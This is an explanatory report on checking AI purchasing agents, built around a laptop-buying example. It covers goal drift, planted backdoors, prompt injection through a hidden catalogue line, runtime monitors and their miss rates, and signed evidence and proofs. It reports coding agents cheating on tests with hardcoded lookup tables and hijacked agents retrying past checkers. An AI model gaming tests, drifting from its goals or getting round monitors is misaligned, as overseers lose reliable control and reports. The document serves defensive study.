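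AuditBench doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Every model in it had something to find, and the investigator could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. False alarms do happen. Altering models' activations to make them more honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Before relying on an auditor's tools, Alder should ask how often they flag a harmless model.

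The companies that build these tools use them cautiously. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, and the team uses interpretability to investigate why models misbehaved. But it doesn't consider the text tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

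### Goal drift over long tasks

Audits mostly use short conversations, but Alder's agent may negotiate for three weeks. Over that time, even a model with no troublesome tendencies at the start can deviate from its instructions, a problem researchers call goal drift.

Arike and colleagues measured goal drift with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without instructing it to switch. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent put into investments suited to its original goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent that invested 80% this way without pressure and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2.

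The study tested four models from 2024. With a plain system prompt, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the goal of profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the goal of low emissions. A firmer prompt, telling the agent to pursue only its stated goal, reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep unsuitable shares than to buy new ones. Alder's agent could similarly stop asking a poor supplier for quotes but never cancel an existing order with it.

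Text length alone didn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply. When they instead used repeated nonsense replies from the agent, drift grew with the number of replies. They concluded that agents tend to imitate their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

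*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Under the original pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Many of them continued to pursue the wrong goal, and only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

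How reliably a model followed its system prompt was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt over a contradictory user message more often than several other models did, yet it drifted easily. It also kept pursuing its old goal after the researchers rewrote the system prompt partway through a run, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning.

These results matter to Alder if it upgrades its model during a negotiation. The new model may have passed its audit, but it would inherit two weeks of notes and messages from the old one. Alder can test the effect of this inheritance by giving the new model a half-finished negotiation in which the previous agent had already stopped comparing prices.

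Much longer runs fail in less regular ways. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceeded 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's context was. The survey also warns that compaction, in which software shortens an agent's history to save space, can silently erase important parts, which for Alder might include the rule about three quotes.

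There is no standard threshold for an acceptable amount of drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several proposed measures and describes them as early and unstandardised. An auditor therefore has to report which measure it used and how long the tested tasks were.

### What theory rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953, as proof that nobody can verify an AI system's goals. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. It states that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has that property. "Never orders from an unapproved supplier" is a property of this kind, so no single procedure can check it for every program.

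The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular program. A model with fixed weights and a limited context can receive only a finite number of inputs, so in principle an auditor could try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 4,096 tokens, there are 10<sup>20,480</sup> inputs of full length. The obstacle is the amount of computation this would take, which the theorem doesn't address.

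The theorem also allows checkers that sometimes answer "don't know". Alder can still check each order against its limits, which requires no proof about the model.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a more troubling result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when someone makes a secret change to the input. They assumed that the trainer is dishonest and that the auditor has a realistic amount of computing power, and they proved two things:

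- If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any model in such a way that an auditor who can only send it inputs can't find one that exposes the difference. Alder and Birch already rely on digital signatures, so they can hardly reject the assumption.
- For certain simple kinds of model, a trainer can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. This proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, including one about lattices, are too hard to solve in practice.

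The second result doesn't cover the transformers that run today's agents, so it leaves open whether somebody with the weights could find a backdoor in Alder's model. Both results are also about deliberate concealment. Nobody has tried to hide a tendency that arose by accident, like picking the top line, so ordinary tests may well find it.

Some defences make a backdoor harder to plant or use. In one simple kind of model, the dishonest trainer uses honest data and tampers only with the random numbers in training. This attack would fail if somebody else supplied those numbers and the trainer proved that it had used them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper's guarantees apply when the correct answers closely follow simple mathematical functions, a condition that negotiating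 for laptops hardly meets. For Alder, this means that no audit through a provider's interface can rule out a backdoor that the provider planted.

### An honest certificate

"This agent is aligned with Alder's goals" is a claim that no current audit can support. An auditor can honestly sign a narrower statement, for example from inside a TEE that also measures the model. An invented example for Alder's agent might read:

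> On 3 December 2026 we tested the agent with the model, system prompt and tools whose hashes appear below. In 3,000 simulated laptop purchases of up to 300 steps each, the agent never chose a more expensive supplier without a reason allowed by its instructions. We could send prompts but had no access to the weights or training data. In a blind trial of our method, we detected a planted purchasing preference in 11 of the 20 models that had one and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 that did not. We do not rule out other hidden tendencies in the model or a backdoor planted by its provider. This result expires when any of the hashes changes, and no later than 3 March 2027.

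The blind trial lets Birch work out how much to trust the certificate. If Birch had thought there was a 10% chance that the model had such a preference, a clean result from a method with a 55% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would lower that chance to about 5%. This might justify a larger order on credit, but Birch would still want the limits on price and quantity. Without the trial figures, Birch couldn't tell whether the auditor had searched thoroughly and found nothing or had used a method that rarely finds anything.

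A certificate has to end when the model's hash changes, because even a small amount of extra training can give a model a new tendency. The auditor would have to run the tests again on the updated model, but may be able to reuse the same tools. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested existing verbalizers on altered copies of the models they were built for, because training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit. A hosted model's certificate holds only as long as the provider can show that it hasn't changed the weights.

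The tests behind the certificate can become out of date even if the model's weights don't change. Suppliers redesign their catalogues, attackers invent new tricks, and a better tool may uncover what an earlier one missed, as when investigators' success in AuditBench rose from 35.5% to 58.0% on the same models. The three-month limit is therefore a judgement about how quickly the agent's surroundings and the audit methods are changing. The certificate can also stop applying sooner if a negotiation goes beyond 300 steps, the most the auditor tested.

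## Comparing an agent's actions with its stated purpose

The auditor's certificate describes Alder's agent as it was on the day of the test. Two weeks into the negotiation, the weights and system prompt still match their hashes, but the agent has since read dozens of web pages and emails, and any of them could have redirected it. Alder has to check the agent's actions during the task to find out whether one did.

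### One order through the checker

Suppose the agent has read the catalogue page with the hidden line and now proposes to order 200 laptops at €899 each. A checker that sits between the agent and Alder's ordering tool could work as follows:

1. It holds the order and collects the context: the officer's request, the intent specification and a log of the agent's earlier tool calls.
2. It compares the order with the specification. The price, quantity and supplier are all acceptable, but the log shows only one request for a quote, and Alder requires three.
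3. It allows the order, asks the officer or stops the order. Here it stops the order, because the agent has broken a definite rule.
4. It signs the verdict, together with hashes of the order and the specification.

The signed verdict is a form of semantic attestation, because it concerns what the agent did and not which files it loaded.

Checking a rule about the order of events requires the whole log. *VIGIL* (2026) can check such rules even when they are written in ordinary language. It converts the agent's tool calls into a typed record of events, fills in the rule with facts from that record, and uses a solver to decide, before the action runs, whether it complies.

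If Alder had never written the rule about three quotes, the solver would have nothing to enforce. A person reading the log might still notice that the agent stopped comparing prices right after opening one supplier's page. Automating that kind of judgement usually takes another language model.

### What the checker should read

Anthropic uses a language model in this role in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, it may make an honest mistake, it may obey an injected instruction, or it may have a goal of its own. The remedy is always to block the action, so the checker doesn't have to work out which reason applies.

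The checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because hostile text comes in through them. A separate probe scans those outputs and warns the agent about suspicious ones. The checker performed worse on overeager actions when it also received the explanations and outputs. With only the tool calls, it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

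The drawback is that the checker can't tell where a detail came from. At Alder, such a checker would never read the hidden line, so the line couldn't affect its verdict, but the checker also couldn't confirm that the supplier had quoted €899. Alder could solve this by having ordinary code extract the prices from suppliers' signed quotes and pass only those numbers to the checker.

### Three designs and their results

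*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's behaviour with a profile of its purpose. AEGIS, a system Li and colleagues built for shared scientific computers, monitors files, programs and network connections. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) combines signed receipts with a group of small auditing models.

| Design | Tested on | Bad behaviour caught | False alarms | Delay |
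|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copty and colleagues | 10,536 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging runs | 93.3% | About 9% | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | 4 kinds of attack, 42 harmless actions | All 4 | None | About 0.5 s |
| Gupta | 150 episodes | Not reported | Under 7% or 9% | About 12 s |

These figures aren't comparable, because each design faced different attacks and counted different things as harmless.

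### Intent-Aware Protection

Copty and colleagues at Microsoft derive an agent's trusted intent from three sources. Organisational intent is company policy, role intent is the agent's job, and developer intent is the agent's configuration, including its system prompt and tools. If they conflict, organisational intent overrides role intent, which overrides developer intent. A lower source may fill gaps but can't permit what a higher one forbids.

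A language model condenses these sources into an Intent Profile with five parts: the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use, the data it may use, and the boundaries at which it must refuse or ask. For Alder's agent, the list of approved suppliers would come from the company's policy, the restriction to office equipment from the agent's role, and the list of ordering tools from its configuration.

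The user's request is not one of the trusted sources. If the procurement officer asked the agent to plan a holiday, the request would be harmless and within the agent's technical abilities, but outside its purpose. Copty and colleagues call this "out of scope". They call deliberate misuse of the agent for another job abusive, and an attack malicious.

To test whether the profile helps to tell these apart, they generated 887 sample interactions across 35 invented agents. They fixed the correct label for each sample before a language model wrote the text. They then gave the same classifier different background information and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it found with the share of its flags that were right:

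| What the classifier knew about the agent | Average F1, all four labels | F1 for out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 2% |
| The policies and configuration as raw text | 45% | 8% |
| The Intent Profile | 79% | 76% |

Raw policies hardly helped. With them, the classifier labelled more than half of the out-of-scope requests as legitimate. One team designed both the profile and the test, which may partly explain the size of the improvement.

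The second experiment used AgentDojo, an outside benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, determines whether each attack succeeded. A monitor read the record of each finished run and scored how suspicious it was. With the profile, the monitor scored a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen other run 94.9% of the time. The figure was 89.7% with the raw configuration and 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request.

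At the default threshold, however, AlignmentCheck raised far fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 1% of runs in which no attack had succeeded, against about 9% for the profile-based monitor. A higher threshold would reduce the 9%, and Copty and colleagues report that their monitor is particularly strong when false alarms have to be rare. Almost all the runs without a successful attack contained a failed one, and only 97 had no attack at all, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms during ordinary work.

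Both kinds of monitor are useful to Alder. A monitor based on the officer's request can detect when the agent departs from the officer's wishes, and one based on the profile can detect when the officer departs from the company's wishes.

One of Copty and colleagues' two detectors classifies the incoming request and its context before the agent acts, and the other reads the record afterwards, so neither checks a proposed order just before it goes out. They also tried using the profile to rewrite inputs before the agent reads them. In simulated responses, this raised the average success rate from 69% without protection to 85%, but the agent's success on legitimate requests fell from 97% to 91%. They didn't measure delay, but they expect a small, fast model to be enough for routine checks, since the demanding step of writing the profile happens only when the agent or its policies change.

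### AEGIS

Li and colleagues avoid most questions of judgement by checking actions against a list of what the job allows. The list covers files, network destinations, programs, running time and the flow of data between projects. A user can write it, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. The system signs the list and ties it to one job number, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

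On each machine, a monitor in the operating system records which files the agent opens, how much data it reads and writes, which programs it starts and where it connects. Every second, the monitor signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier's verdict ranges from compliant to a critical violation, and the system responds more severely to worse violations. It can slow the agent down, cut its access to shared files, suspend the job, or end the job and cancel the agent's credentials.

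The verifier also links the actions of different agents across the cluster. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, the verifier raises an alert unless the two have permission to share data. This matters when one hijacked agent copies secret data to a shared folder and a second sends it out, because each agent looks harmless by itself. A comparison tool that analysed one agent at a time missed all four attacks.

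AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The detection delay was half a second because the attacks began midway between two reports. With reports every 100 milliseconds, the delay fell to 50 milliseconds, and the verifier's share of processor time rose from 0.04% to 0.44%. Recording file access adds more overhead, increasing the running time by 24% in a stress test that only opened files.

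The perfect detection rate is based on very few attacks. In a controlled version of the test, disabling any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through, which suggests that each attack suited a particular check. The absence of false alarms in 42 actions is also weak evidence, because at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

Up to about 500 bytes had left the machine before AEGIS detected an attack. That loss is tiny if the attacker wants a large dataset, but 500 bytes is enough for an order for 200 laptops. Alder would therefore need a checker that holds each order until the check is complete.

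Cluster-wide correlation would help if several of Alder's purchasing agents each ordered 150 laptops under the same limit of 200, but not if Alder's agent colluded with Birch's, because no single verifier monitors both companies.

The hidden line in the catalogue would still get past AEGIS unless somebody had included the rule about three quotes. Otsuka and colleagues note the same limit in Agent Behavioral Contracts, another set of run-time rules.

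### The Verifiability-First Architecture

Gupta's design starts from an intent specification that lists the agent's goals, forbidden actions, policies and the conditions that require extra oversight. Every tool call passes through a wrapper, which rejects calls to undeclared tools. For each permitted call, a separate service signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output.

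Small auditing models read the log of receipts while the agent works. They score its behaviour using fixed rules, a classifier trained on good and bad behaviour, and a comparison of the agent's explanations with its goals. If the combined score falls below a threshold, the system asks the agent to explain its choice, signs the explanation and compares it with the receipts. Meanwhile, a controller can pause the agent or block its tools.

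Because the receipts contain only hashes, the auditing models also need the original text to see whether a laptop cost €780 or €899.

The average time to detect a problem was 11.9 seconds, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor. Other results are hard to interpret, because the paper's text and its results table disagree:

| Measure | In the text | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Under 7% | 9% |
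| Time to fix a problem after detecting it | About 6 s | 9.2 s |
| Faster detection than the log monitor | 12.4% | 45%, from the times above |

A short detection time means little without a detection rate, since a system could find the obvious problems quickly and miss the rest. The receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of events in 85% of episodes, compared with 73% for the log monitor. One would expect a higher figure if every action really left a receipt.

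The auditors run alongside the agent to avoid slowing it down, so a bad order could reach Birch 12 seconds before Alder knew about it. Alder could ask Birch to treat every order as provisional for a minute, or make the agent wait for the auditors before taking any action that commits money.

### Declaring intent before each step

Another approach makes the agent state its purpose before it acts, and a separate component then compares the statement with the action. The statement can be sincere, mistaken or false:

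- Alder's agent writes that it is ordering from Birch because Birch gave the lowest of three quotes, and this is true.
- After reading the hidden line, it writes that Alder has already chosen this supplier. It accurately reports the basis for its decision, but the basis is wrong.
- It writes that it is ordering the cheapest suitable laptop, when it has actually picked the first one on the page. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

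Comparing an agent's declaration with its actions exposes a false declaration only if the actions visibly contradict it. The mistaken declaration passes this check because the agent does exactly what it declared. To catch the mistake, the checker has to compare the declaration with Alder's own specification.

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) tested declarations of purpose on coding agents. Before each command, the agent had to choose one of seven purposes, such as collecting information or making a lasting change, and give a reason. The software around the agent compared the files before and after the command. If the agent had declared that it was only reading but a file had changed, the software recorded a contradiction.

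The agents faced programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Two models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. In 44 of those, the agent's stated reason revealed the cheating. One agent, for example, described a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The automatic comparison found contradictions in only three runs, and the stated reasons had already revealed the cheating in all three.

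The number is low partly because most cheating went through the file-editing tools. The software assigned the purpose for those tools itself, so there was no declaration to contradict. People found the 44 admissions by reading the reasons, so automating the check would require a language model to read them. The models also had no particular reason to hide what they were doing, and a model trained to conceal its objective would probably confess less often.

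*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a standard format for declarations. The document is an individual's draft at the IETF and expires on 10 December 2026. With each requested action, the agent submits its goal, the basis for its decision, its confidence and whether it thinks a person should decide. An enforcement component signs this record before ruling on the request. After the action, the component compares the names of the declared and executed actions character by character. A mismatch suspends the session until a person intervenes.

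This comparison is exact but narrow. If the action is called "order laptops", an order placed after one quote matches as well as an order placed after three. One of the draft's example policies also permits an action only if the agent reports a confidence of at least 0.8, but the agent can meet that condition just by writing 0.8. Sato acknowledges that a declaration doesn't prove intent. It is useful because the agent can't invent a different explanation afterwards.

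In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026), the server verifies the agent's claims about an action without trusting the agent's reasoning. In a small test, 95% of checks took less than 0.33 milliseconds. A reduced version, which only checked that the tool, resource and effect matched, let through actions that broke other conditions. Alder's server could similarly check the claim "three suppliers have quoted" against its own log, but it has no record it could use to check "this is the best laptop for the sales team".

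### Why most alarms are false

Suppose Alder's agents take 100,000 actions in a year, and 20 of them are off purpose. A checker that catches 95% of off-purpose actions finds 19. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,980, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only one alert in 54 is real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each takes a person 85 hours. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02%.

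Anthropic reduces false alarms by checking in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, and the model reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions flagged, of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With Alder's 100,000 actions, the two stages together would raise about 400 false alarms and catch about 17 of the 20 bad actions. The filter alone would catch 19 but raise about 8,500 false alarms.

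People are poor at handling large numbers of alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the checker stopped 89% of the same ones. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so Alder's officer might do better. But if the officer did no better than the testers, only two or three of the 19 real alerts would lead to a blocked action.

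Claude Code therefore sends most refusals back to the agent, which can look for another way to do the task. It involves a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry once, but a hijacked agent can retry too. If the checker missed 17% of bad actions and each attempt were independent, an agent with three attempts would get a bad action through 43% of the time.

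Alder can reduce false alarms by choosing which actions to check. Suppose that only 500 of the 100,000 actions are orders and that all 20 bad actions are among them. The original checker, applied only to orders, would still catch 19 of the bad actions and raise about five false alarms. But bad actions may not all be orders. An agent can also harm Alder by revealing Alder's maximum price to Birch in an ordinary email, so Alder needs to check outgoing messages as well.

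### Who judges the judge

A checker that is itself a language model can make the same mistakes as the agent. Copty and colleagues used GPT-4o for both the agent and the monitors, and the monitors read the tool outputs in which the attackers had planted instructions. The attacks were aimed at the agent, so the results don't show how a monitor would respond to a hidden instruction to approve the order.

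*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) has several isolated evaluators judge each proposed action. Each receives the same description of the action and signs its own verdict, with any objections. A gate then checks that the evaluators are sufficiently different, applies any vetoes, and requires more approvals for riskier actions.

If three evaluators each missed 17% of bad actions independently and any of them could veto, all three would miss only 0.5%, but they could raise up to three times as many false alarms as one evaluator. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Three copies of that checker would tend to misread the same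 request.

The checker itself needs testing with planted bad actions, and a person needs to review a sample of the actions it allowed. Its miss rate depends heavily on the test. Published miss rates for Anthropic's checker include 17% on real overeager actions, 5.7% on synthetic attempts to steal data and 11% on the commands in the study with paid testers. The miss rate on attacks that the firm Apollo Research designed to defeat the checker fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 17% figure is based on 52 actions, so the true rate could be between roughly 8% and 30%. None of these tests involved buying anything, so Alder would have to measure the miss rate for purchases itself.

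Fixed rules are easier to judge because anyone can read and rerun them. Alder can have a program enforce the rules on price, quantity and number of quotes, and let the language model stop an order or ask the officer, but never override the program. If someone persuaded or hijacked the model, it could then fail to stop a bad order within the limits, but it couldn't approve one outside them.

### What Birch learns from the verdict

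Suppose Alder sends its order with a signed verdict of "allowed". If Alder signed the verdict with its ordinary key, Birch learns only that Alder says it checked the order. If the checker ran in a TEE with a published hash, as in Jin and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail system, Birch also learns that that checker processed the order, but not that the verdict was right.

Birch also can't repeat the comparison, because Alder keeps its specification confidential. A vague specification, such as "buy office equipment", would let almost any order pass. Birch could therefore ask for an auditor's statement about the specification and for the checker's error rates on purchases.

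*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes that a company sharing evidence should list the fields it left out and name the intended recipient and purpose of the rest. Birch could then see, for example, that Alder had omitted the number of quotes, and decide whether that mattered.

Birch probably cares more about whether Alder will repudiate the order than about whether Alder got a good price. A verdict tied to this exact order helps Birch even if the checker was wrong, because it records that Alder's own control examined the order and allowed it. For an order worth €169,000, Birch may still prefer a verdict of "asked", with the officer's signed approval attached.

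## Attaching evidence to each action

Birch can't judge whether an order suits Alder's purpose, but it could check narrower facts, such as whether the price matches its quote and whether Alder's finance department has approved Birch as a supplier. If Alder attached evidence for each fact, Birch might not need to know anything about the agent's goals.

### Whether to verify actions or agents

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) argues that institutions already control people with dangerous powers in this way. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug in the United States needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration. A separate authority vouches for each of these, and nobody examines the doctor's reasoning.

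*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) takes this argument furthest. Two parties write their agreement as a formal contract, and the agent attaches to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before making the call. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract sets a budget of €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later, following instructions injected through an email, tries to send the passport to a stranger. Neither call has a valid proof, so the Airlock refuses both without detecting the self-interest or the injection.

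This guarantee holds for any agent, even a malicious one, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the agent. Audits of a model's goals give no comparable guarantee, because they miss many hidden tendencies and no longer apply once the model changes. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and its description of what each tool does.

The main objection is that a permitted action can serve the wrong end. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a doctor can meet every procedural requirement and still prescribe for an illegitimate purpose, and that an agent can split a harmful goal into permitted steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw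 invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable.

A checker can catch this if it records where the file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks the origin of each file and compares the result of an action with the user's restriction. With one of their two test agents, blocking everything that the monitor flagged or couldn't assess reduced forbidden outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, and completed legitimate tasks from 104 to 100 out of 120. The monitor caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without its record of those steps.

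But the monitor needs a written restriction to compare against, in this case "summary totals only". Where nobody can write a precise rule, Ciliberto and colleagues let a contract refer the judgement to an agreed expert. This expert can be a language model with a fixed prompt, though the model can misjudge.

The case for checking only actions is therefore stronger for Birch than for Alder. Birch mainly needs to know that an order is genuine, authorised and payable, and signed facts can show this. Alder also wants the purchase to be a good one, which rules can only partly specify, so it still has reason to audit the model and compare the agent's actions with their purpose.

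### Independent signatures on each fact

In Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, called institutional attestation, the agent can't carry out a protected action itself. It collects signed evidence from independent services, called oracles, and takes it to a hub that makes the decision. Suppose Alder runs the hub, and only the hub can place orders. Once the agent has finished negotiating, the order would go as follows:

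1. The agent tells the hub that it wants to order laptops. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to each oracle. The oracle checks one fact and signs a statement with four fields: the oracle's name, the request identifier, an expiry time and the fact.
3. The agent brings the statements to the hub. The hub checks each signature against a key registered in advance, then confirms that every identifier matches and that no statement is missing or out of date.
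4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts. If the policy permits the order, the hub places it or gives the agent a narrow token to do so.
5. The hub records the decision and its evidence in a log.

Alder might require these statements:

| Who signs | Fact | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's finance department | Birch is an approved supplier | One day |
| Alder's accounting system | The agent has ordered no laptops so far, and the budget is available | Ten minutes |
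| Birch | 200 laptops at €845 each, delivered by 10 February | Ten minutes |
| Two other approved suppliers | Their own final quotes for the same laptops | Ten minutes |

The agent can't invent a quote, because it doesn't have the suppliers' signing keys. It also can't reuse an old one, because the signature covers the identifier and the expiry time. Since the hub receives all three prices, its policy could also send any order above the lowest price to the officer. That rule would have stopped the €899 order when another supplier was offering €780.

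False information can enter through an oracle, because a valid signature doesn't make a statement true. Birch could promise laptops it doesn't have, finance's list could be out of date, or a thief could steal an oracle's key. Two of the three suppliers might also have the same owner, so their quotes wouldn't be independent.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no timings, and expects the overhead to be too high for many routine actions. Waiting for five signatures matters little for one large order that took three weeks to negotiate, but it would be a burden if Alder did it for every email.

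### When the price changes before payment

Suppose Birch signs its quote of €845 at 14:00 and the hub approves the order at 14:05. At 14:07 Birch raises its price to €869, and at 14:08 the agent tries to pay €173,800 instead of €169,000.

If the hub's token allows any laptop order from Birch at up to €900 each, the payment succeeds, although nobody has compared the new price with the other quotes. If the token allows only a payment of €169,000 to Birch, the payment fails, and the agent must collect new evidence or hold Birch to its signed quote.

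Das describes how a payment gateway can enforce an exact approval. The approval contains a hash of the request, including the destination, amount and currency. The gateway reconstructs the request from the data it receives, hashes it and checks that the two hashes match. It marks the approval as used at the moment it releases the payment, so a second attempt to use it fails. Das specifies ten test cases but has published no code or timings.

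Security engineers call this kind of change a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong created 66 tasks to study it in agents (*Mind the Gap*, 2025). Their three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work found that ten open-source browser agents had the problem, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

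Expiry times shorten the gap but don't close it. Birch could truthfully report at 14:00 that it has 200 laptops in stock and sell them to someone else at 14:06. Alder could instead ask Birch to sign a reservation that lasts until 14:10. Birch could still break that promise, but Alder would have signed evidence that it did.

### A rule turned into a short proof

To check the hub's decision for itself, Birch would have to see all the evidence, including its competitors' prices. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a short proof to the action instead:

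1. The author of a policy writes it as a logical formula.
2. A compiler turns the formula and the details of the action into equations.
3. The agent, or a separate program, constructs a proof that the equations hold.
4. The recipient checks the proof with an approved verification key and rejects the action if the check fails.

In Gabbay's translation, zero means true and any positive number means false. The statement "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A range check gives 0 if the number is within the range and 1 otherwise.

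Suppose Birch is supplier number 7 on Alder's list and the only other approved supplier is number 12. Alder's rule is that the order must go to one of them, for exactly 200 laptops at no more than €900 each. For supplier s, quantity q and price p, the rule becomes:

(s − 7)² × (s − 12)² + (q − 200)² + (0 if p ≤ 900, otherwise 1)

An order to Birch for 200 laptops at €845 gives 0. Ordering 201 laptops gives 1, and ordering from supplier 9 gives 4 × 9 = 36. No term can be negative, so one violation can't cancel out another.

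The certificate contains the policy's identifier, the action, any public data, the verification key, a hash of the proof system's settings, and the proof. The proof shows that there are private data that make the total zero. If the private data include the competing quotes and Alder's €900 limit, Birch can check the order without seeing the quotes or the limit.

However, the agent could invent private data that satisfy the formula, such as two quotes that no supplier gave, so the formula must also require a valid signature from each supplier on its quote and from finance on the limit. A false statement from one of these signers would still be accepted, as it would at the hub.

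Gabbay also cautions that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the compiler is free of bugs. If a faulty compiler dropped the last term of Alder's rule, an order at €9,000 a laptop would receive a valid certificate.

Gabbay reports no performance measurements. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) reports them for a much simpler rule, that a hidden amount is within a limit. Its method proves this by showing that the limit minus the amount isn't negative. Producing the proof took 6.2 milliseconds, checking it took 1.0 millisecond, and the proof was 608 bytes. Proving compliance with a policy that has many conditions and signatures would take longer.

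### Zero-knowledge authorisation

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to check whether a single agent may make a single request. With this method, Alder's agent could show Cedar that a €4,800 freight booking is within its limit without revealing that the limit is €6,000.

A one-time setup produces a key for making proofs and another for checking them. For each request, the agent publishes its identifier, hashes of the request and its context, the policy's identifier, a nonce and the time. It then proves that it knows private values that meet four conditions:

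- Its secret key matches its public identifier.
- The request matches the published hash.
- The context, such as the current risk level, matches its own hash.
- The request, the context and the agent's private attributes, such as its spending limit, satisfy the policy.

Cedar's gateway checks the proof and confirms that the nonce hasn't been used before and that the time is recent. The agent can't use the proof for a different booking, because the hash wouldn't match.

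Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype that leaves out the context and has a single built-in policy. Preparing the inputs took 62 milliseconds, making the proof took 352 and checking it took 309. The proof was 805 bytes long. These times include restarting the software for each step, so they probably overstate how long the cryptography takes. The prototype's proof system also requires everyone to trust whoever ran the setup.

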